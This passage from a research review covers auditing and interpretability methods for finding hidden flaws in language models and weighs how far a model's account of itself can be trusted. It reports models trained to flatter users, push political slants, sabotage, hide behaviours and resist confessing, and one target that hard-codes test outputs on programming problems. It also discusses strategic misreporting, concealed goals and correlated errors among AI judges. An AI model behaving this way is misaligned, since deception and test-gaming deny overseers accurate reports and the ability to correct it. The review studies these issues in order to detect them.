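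Comparing tools requires more than one flawed model, since a tool may happen to suit a particular model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore made four versions of Llama 3.3 70B for each of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia in policy discussions. Two versions learned the behaviour from documents describing it and two from example conversations. Within each pair, one received more effective training against confessing. Shenoy and colleagues tested their adapter on these 56 models. In the *AuditBench* study, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model 16 times per tool and also had ten guesses.

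| What the agent has | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Target continues raw text, prompts by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Target writes the user's next message, prompts by a helper model | 53.2% |
| Target continues an answer already begun, prompts by a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Conversations from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
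| Target steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

The target had learned to guard its normal replies, so the best methods make it write something else. These methods don't need access to the target's internals, but they do need a helper to run them on many different prompts. Without the helper, the agent never tried raw text in two thirds of the runs where it could have.

The value of tools that read or alter activations depended on how the target was trained. For models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points. The tools did help with a model that criticises proposed AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which revealed features for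 AI governance and criticism of government, and in 14 with an activation oracle. However, two of the methods that use only prompts reached 15.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that good evidence did not always lead the agent to the answer. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected output only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. In other runs, a tool distracted the agent from an approach that would have worked. For example, models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have.

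These success rates don't measure how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless ones. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. This is encouraging, but five models are a small sample, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing.

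### Why planted flaws are easier to read

Activation oracles and NLAs have helped investigators in auditing games but, surprisingly, were no use on CHIVE's ordinary behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted flaw often leaves something in the activations that doesn't belong in the conversation. For example, when a model has been trained to hint at the secret word "moon", an investigator can find the word by looking for concepts that are active just before the model replies but appear nowhere in the text.

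The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually already in the text. Gemma's activations probably represent the default "xqc" along with everything else in the prompt, so finding it there doesn't show that it determined the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues raise the related concern that narrow fine-tuning, as used on their own models, changes a small and fairly readable part of what a network represents. A flaw that emerged gradually during normal training might be harder to find.

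The two kinds of test also require different information. An auditor can use a vague lead such as "AI regulation", because it suggests what to ask the target next. CHIVE's predictors already had a specific cause to assess and could not question the target, so a vague lead helped them much less. Good results in an auditing game are therefore weak evidence that a tool can explain why a model made an ordinary mistake.

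### When the investigator is also the target

Qwen3.5-397B's investigation of itself is the clearest case of a model finding the causes of its own behaviour by experiment. Karvonen and colleagues report that it produced successful investigations for less than a tenth of Opus's cost. But they did not compare it with an outside investigator on the same behaviours, and no study appears to have done so. Any advantage a model has in investigating itself would have to come from choosing better edits, since an edit has the same effect whoever proposes it. For example, a model with self-knowledge might find the cause in three experiments instead of ten.

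Researchers have made direct comparisons when the model answers questions without running experiments. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) added a third role, the *observer*, to Qwen3.6-27B, alongside the user and the assistant. The observer answers questions about what the assistant did or would do. It runs on the same network as the assistant, so it can use the activations behind the assistant's answers as well as the text. Its training began with about 45,000 questions and answers about the assistant's behaviour.

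The test was to detect misbehaviour such as sycophancy, lies and cheating on coding tasks, none of which the training targeted. The table gives average AUROC when the models answered without reasoning first.

| Who judges Qwen's behaviour | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The trained observer | 0.907 |
| GLM-5.3, a larger model, reading the conversation | 0.828 |
| An activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Qwen itself, untrained, reading the conversation as an outsider would | 0.793 |
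| Qwen itself, untrained, asked directly | 0.776 |
| Inkling-Small, trained on the observer's data | 0.684 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, trained on the observer's data | 0.647 |

Inkling-Small and Nemotron are larger than Qwen and learned from the same data, so the researchers take their low scores as evidence of privileged access. But self-knowledge probably doesn't explain all of this large gap. Both models did worse than GLM-5.3, and worse than Qwen when it simply read the conversation, although neither GLM-5.3 nor Qwen had any of this training. Something else must have held them back, such as a poor fit between the models and the training. A closely related model with the same training would be a fairer comparison. The observer's lead over GLM-5.3 also disappeared when both reasoned before answering (0.823 against 0.822), which the researchers attribute mainly to the answer format.

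They also point out that the observer may only have learned to predict the assistant's behavior, without reading any internal state that the assistant's outputs don't reflect. Injecting a known concept into the assistant's activations and asking the observer about it would help to test this.

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) tests whether fine-tuned models can describe hidden flaws planted in them. Kutsyk and Zieliński first tried Shenoy and colleagues' introspection adapter on seven behaviours planted in versions of Qwen3-14B. Its rate of correct reports ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the behaviour, and where it failed, it named a wrong behaviour more than 95% of the time. They then trained a new adapter for each model, using the activations that the model's fine-tuning data produced. These adapters detected all seven behaviours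 and roughly halved the rate of invented reports.

This method requires the fine-tuning data, which an outside model could read too. Kutsyk and Zieliński reply that the reports also predicted broad misalignment that was not obvious from the data. To show that the model has an advantage over an outsider, a study would have to give a capable outside investigator the same data and the same chance to question the model.

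## When can a model's account of itself be trusted?

When a model reports a hidden flaw, or a verbaliser describes an activation, the explanation comes from a neural network that nobody understands either. The LessWrong post *interpretability is becoming increasingly uninterpretable* makes this complaint about natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which are as opaque as the models they describe. According to this *regress objection*, explaining one black box with another only moves the problem. Someone who doubts a verbaliser's description could train another network to explain the verbaliser, but would then have to trust that network too, and so on.

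Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede much of this. They cannot tell which part of an activation led the verbaliser to a particular statement, and they warn that it could infer things the activation doesn't contain. A simple classifier leaves much less room for fabrication, although it can't describe an activation in sentences.

### Checking an answer without trusting its author

If someone tells you that 8,051 is 83 × 97, you can check by multiplying, without knowing how they found the factors. A computer can likewise check a formal proof without information about who wrote it or how. The reply to the regress objection is that explanations can be checked in the same way. If an explainer attributes Gemma's randomNum mistake to the parameter names, anyone can rename the parameters and count the mistakes, and the count doesn't depend on how the explainer works.

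The post accepts part of this reply. People trust AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins, because scientists have validated its predictions. The post recommends placing less trust in more complex interpretability tools, but only because the most important questions about models have no known answers to check the tools against.

A commenter on the post points out that simple tools can mislead too. While studying a small transformer, the commenter read an attention head's weights directly and concluded that it had learned to match parentheses. A few test sentences showed that the head attended to the latest bracket and didn't track nesting depth. The commenter concludes that it matters whether someone can test the claim, not how complex the tool is.

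An experiment is weaker than a proof, because a correct proof settles the theorem and a successful experiment only rules out the explanations that predicted a different result.

### Claims that no experiment can settle

The reply fails when there is nothing to test the claim against. For example, nobody can look up whether Claude believed the blackmail scenario was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could only try to make Claude more or less suspicious and check that the NLA's measure moved in the same direction. Two of the researchers also graded 186 descriptions by hand and found 97% agreement with the automated grader, but this shows only that the grader reads the descriptions correctly, not that they are true.

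The regress objection is strongest for claims about *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. The commenter concedes that such claims may not yield testable predictions. Suppose an explainer claims that a model behaved well only because it suspected it was being tested. To check this, an experimenter would have to remove the suspicion and see whether the behaviour changed. But confirming that the suspicion was gone would require the model's own report or another reading of its activations, which is the kind of evidence in doubt.

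### When the explainer and the target make the same mistake

People often ask another model whether the explanation is right instead of running an experiment. This helps only if the two models make different mistakes. If an explainer also treated "max" and "min" as limits, it would label Gemma's answer correct and identify no error to explain.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models share errors on multiple-choice questions. When two of 71 models from one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Some of the excess may arise because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. But models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made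 them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar errors, and that harder questions did little to explain this. Models that are better at explaining may therefore be worse at catching each other's remaining errors.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models will both accept a false claim:

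false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the rates are 10% and 5% and the errors are independent, a false claim has a 0.5% chance of being accepted by both models. That chance rises to about 2.5% with a correlation of 0.3, and to at most 5% if the first model accepts every false claim that the second accepts.

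In tests of 15 open models, pairing a model with one from a different family did little to reduce false agreement. With one kind of classifier reading the models' activations, it lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, false agreement rose slightly. Reading activations instead of answers reduced false agreement from 13% to 9%, but only because the classifiers were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' answers.

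Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. For example, they ask two models whether 61 is smaller than 72, then separately whether it is larger. If both models say yes to both questions, they share an error. In the worst case reported for models' answers, 37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false, and this check could show that at least 11% were false. The check misses cases where both models are consistently wrong, accepting "larger" and rejecting "smaller". These experiments used fixed factual claims, and Gorbett and colleagues suggest that errors may be more correlated when one model judges text that another has written.

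### One mistake in a million labels

Shared errors become more serious when one explainer labels a whole network. Barez and colleagues warn that a single explainer can repeat the same systematic error on every feature it analyses. Many human researchers working on the same network would make different mistakes, and some would notice each other's.

When Parkhamchuk and Payne checked 50 automated labels by hand, seven described a feature's input although the feature was about the model's next word. If that rate held for a million features, 140,000 labels would be wrong in the same way. Someone searching the labels for features that make a model produce insults might find only features that respond to insults. Running the same explainer again would probably produce the same labels, so agreement between the two runs would not show that the labels are correct.

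The errors can also pass to later explainers. Suppose an explainer mislabels 10% of features, and developers train its successor on those labels. If the successor copies these errors and mislabels 5% of the remaining features, the total rises to 14.5%. The successor's score may still improve if the scoring model learned from the same labels. Barez and colleagues call this a *spurious feedback loop*, in which the measures of interpretability improve but understanding does not.

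NLAs carry a similar risk because their training starts from another model's guesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

Barez and colleagues propose that human experts review a random sample of explanations, perhaps 5%, without knowing which the automated checks have flagged. For a million features, that means 50,000 reviews, or more than 800 hours at one minute each. A much smaller sample could still reveal a common mistake, but not one confined to a few rare and important features.

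### Why a 5% false-positive rate can ruin a search

Suppose a developer wants to find the features involved in deception, and one feature in a thousand is. An explainer examines a million features. It correctly flags all 1,000 that are involved, but also flags 5% of the other 999,000, which is 49,950 features. The probability that a flagged feature is really involved is:

1,000 / (1,000 + 49,950) = 2.0%

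The explainer is correct for 95% of all features, but almost everything it flags is a false alarm, so the developer has to examine about 51 flagged features to find one that matters.

A second test would help if its errors were independent of the first test's. The table shows what happens if the second test also catches every real case and has a 5% false-positive rate, and the developer keeps only the features that both tests flag.

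| Tests | False alarms | Share of flagged features that are real |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 49,950 | 2.0% |
| Two tests with independent errors | 2,498 | 28.6% |
| Two tests with an error correlation of 0.3 | 16,733 | 5.6% |
| Two tests with identical errors | 49,950 | 2.0% |

Even a modest correlation removes most of the benefit of the second test. A single test would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1% for half the features it flags to be real.

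Medical screening has the same problem. *Doctor, what does my positive test mean?* describes a prenatal test for chromosomal abnormalities that affect 1 in 1,000 pregnancies at age 20 and 1 in 38 at age 42. A positive result from the same test is correct about 2% of the time at age 20 and 34% at age 42. According to *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*, clinicians who are given a test's accuracy as conditional probabilities correctly work out what a positive result means in only about 10% of cases. Developers who read that an explainer is "95% accurate" could easily make the same mistake.

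### When a model has a motive to mislead

These calculations assume that errors are accidental. A model may also misreport because training rewarded it for doing so, or because an honest report would threaten its aims. Barez and colleagues call this *strategic misreporting*. For example, a model trained on user ratings may give the explanation it expects the user to like, and a misaligned model may hide its real objective. Researchers have shown that language models can write misleading explanations.

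Such errors are harder to deal with than confabulation because they occur where an honest answer would be most useful. Asking again may not help, since a model with a stable motive can give the same false answer every time.

In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez proposes judging explanations by whether they help an expert catch the model's errors, rather than by whether they satisfy the user. In one example, a system attributes a patient's tiredness to iron deficiency because it is common at the patient's age. A doctor who knows the patient belongs to a group in which the deficiency appears differently can spot the error. By this standard, an explanation fails if it convinces the doctor of a wrong diagnosis. This reduces the reward for pleasing people, but it works only for errors the expert can recognise.

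### Four checks on one self-report

Barez and colleagues recommend four checks on what a model reports about itself. Suppose a user writes "Here is my business plan" and asks a model to score it. The model gives the plan 8 out of 10 and explains, "I scored it highly because the budget is realistic. I am 90% sure this was the main reason."

The most direct check is *causal intervention*. Researchers replace the budget with an absurd one and ask for a new score several times. They also keep the original budget and change "my business plan" to "a competitor's business plan". If the absurd budget lowers the average score only to 7.8, but the change of author lowers it to 5, the model's explanation is wrong and the model was probably flattering the user. Researchers can also intervene inside the network by replacing the activations over the budget with those from the absurd version.

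Researchers then look for *agreement with other methods*. They might train a classifier to tell from the activations whether the budget is realistic, or look for a sparse-autoencoder feature that represents this. They also need to check that suppressing the feature lowers the score, because the model could represent the budget accurately without using that information.

To check *stability*, they reword the question, for example as "What most affected your score?", and sample several answers. The model should keep naming the budget. It should also give similar reasons for similar plans if other methods show that it processed them in the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that activation oracles' scores shifted by as much as 10% in either direction when they rephrased a question. A leading question such as "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" also suggests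 an answer, which the oracle can then make up an explanation for.

*Calibration* is how well a model's stated confidence, such as "90% sure", matches how often its reports are right. To test it, researchers need many reports with the same stated confidence. If they test 200 "90% sure" reports and interventions support about 180, the confidence is justified. If interventions support only 120, "90% sure" from this model means about 60%.

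Some checks are stronger than others. Claude's claim to have carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59 would probably stay the same if the question were reworded, because the school method is such a familiar answer. The claim would also pass a test that changed 36 to 37, because the sum changes exactly as the school method predicts. Only experiments on the circuit could show that Claude used another method. Agreement between methods is weak evidence if they share errors, and checking calibration requires another way to find out which reports are true.

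### Why "I have no hidden goal" proves little

All four checks work best when a report names a cause that researchers can change. A report that the model has no hidden goal gives them nothing specific to change. Barez and colleagues conclude that self-report cannot show that a model has no deceptive reasoning or hidden objectives.

A model without a hidden goal would say that it has none. So would a model that was concealing one, or a model that had one but could not put it into words. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and that a model with such a goal would deny it 80% of the time. A truthful model without one always denies it. After a denial, the probability of a hidden goal is:

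(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 1) = 8.2%

The denial is evidence, but it barely changes the estimate. If models with hidden goals always denied them, it would change nothing.

Reading the activations avoids relying on the model's honesty, but a failed search is reassuring only to the extent that it would have found the goal if it existed. In the investigation of Haiku, someone with only the NLA for the later layer would have missed the motive. An NLA also writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. They also suspect that some information may be "unverbalizable", meaning that no verbaliser could express it.

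### A model that teaches its user

Self-explanation is more promising when the model has no reason to mislead. Kim and colleagues propose teaching conversations, which they call *agentic interpretability*, that depend on the model's cooperation. The model learns what the person understands, and the person learns to predict the model. Tools for inspecting activations do not offer this.

Kim and colleagues' main example is teaching people concepts that the model has and humans lack. In earlier work, researchers taught chess grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program that plays better than any human. Kim and colleagues imagine a language model doing this kind of teaching. It would find out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with long-term positional play, then set puzzles just beyond the player's current ability. To test whether the player had learned the concept or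 had only found the lesson convincing, researchers would show the player new positions and ask whether the concept applies.

Current models often can't accurately explain their own behavior, so the user and the model may have to investigate it together in conversation. These conversations are hard to evaluate because each person's replies change what the model explains next. Information about the user helps a model teach well, but it could also make the model better at telling the user what they want to hear.

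Kim and colleagues concede that a deceptive model may require other methods, but they suggest that its explanations could still be useful in what they call "open-model surgery". Researchers would disable or strengthen parts of the network while asking the model to explain the effects, much as surgeons talk to a patient during brain surgery. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with changes that the researchers control.

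This test could expose a lie, but an honest model might also fail it. If the model had no access to the part that the researchers disabled, it might invent an explanation that contradicted the experiment. The contradiction would show that the explanation was wrong, but it wouldn't show that the model meant to deceive.

### Can a system hold a complete model of itself?

There may also be limits that no training could remove. No system can correctly predict every answer it gives. If someone asks a model "Will you answer 'no' to this question?", both "yes" and "no" are wrong. A complete self-model would have to contain a model of itself, which would contain another, and so on, but this regress does not prove that a complete self-model is impossible, since a computer program can print its own complete source code.

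The practical limits are tighter. Llama-3.1-8B has about 8 billion weights, but its activation for one token at one layer has 4,096 numbers, so it can represent only a tiny part of its weights at once. It can still predict some of its own answers by simulating itself, which doesn't require a stored description of the network. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes a related worry that faithful explanations must become more complex as systems do. If so, a complete explanation of a large model might be too long for anyone to use, even if the model could produce it.

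Warwick Business School points out that people can't inspect their own neural circuits, yet they explain themselves, ask each other for reasons and test the answers with "what if" questions. Their explanations are often wrong, as the stockings experiment showed, but people don't need a complete self-model to give useful ones.

How complete an explanation has to be depends on the question. "The names max and min misled me" leaves out nearly everything that happened inside Gemma, but a programmer can use it to decide what to rename and then check whether the change worked. Someone who wants to know that Gemma will never make a dangerous mistake needs a much more complete explanation, because any part of the network it leaves out could cause such a mistake.
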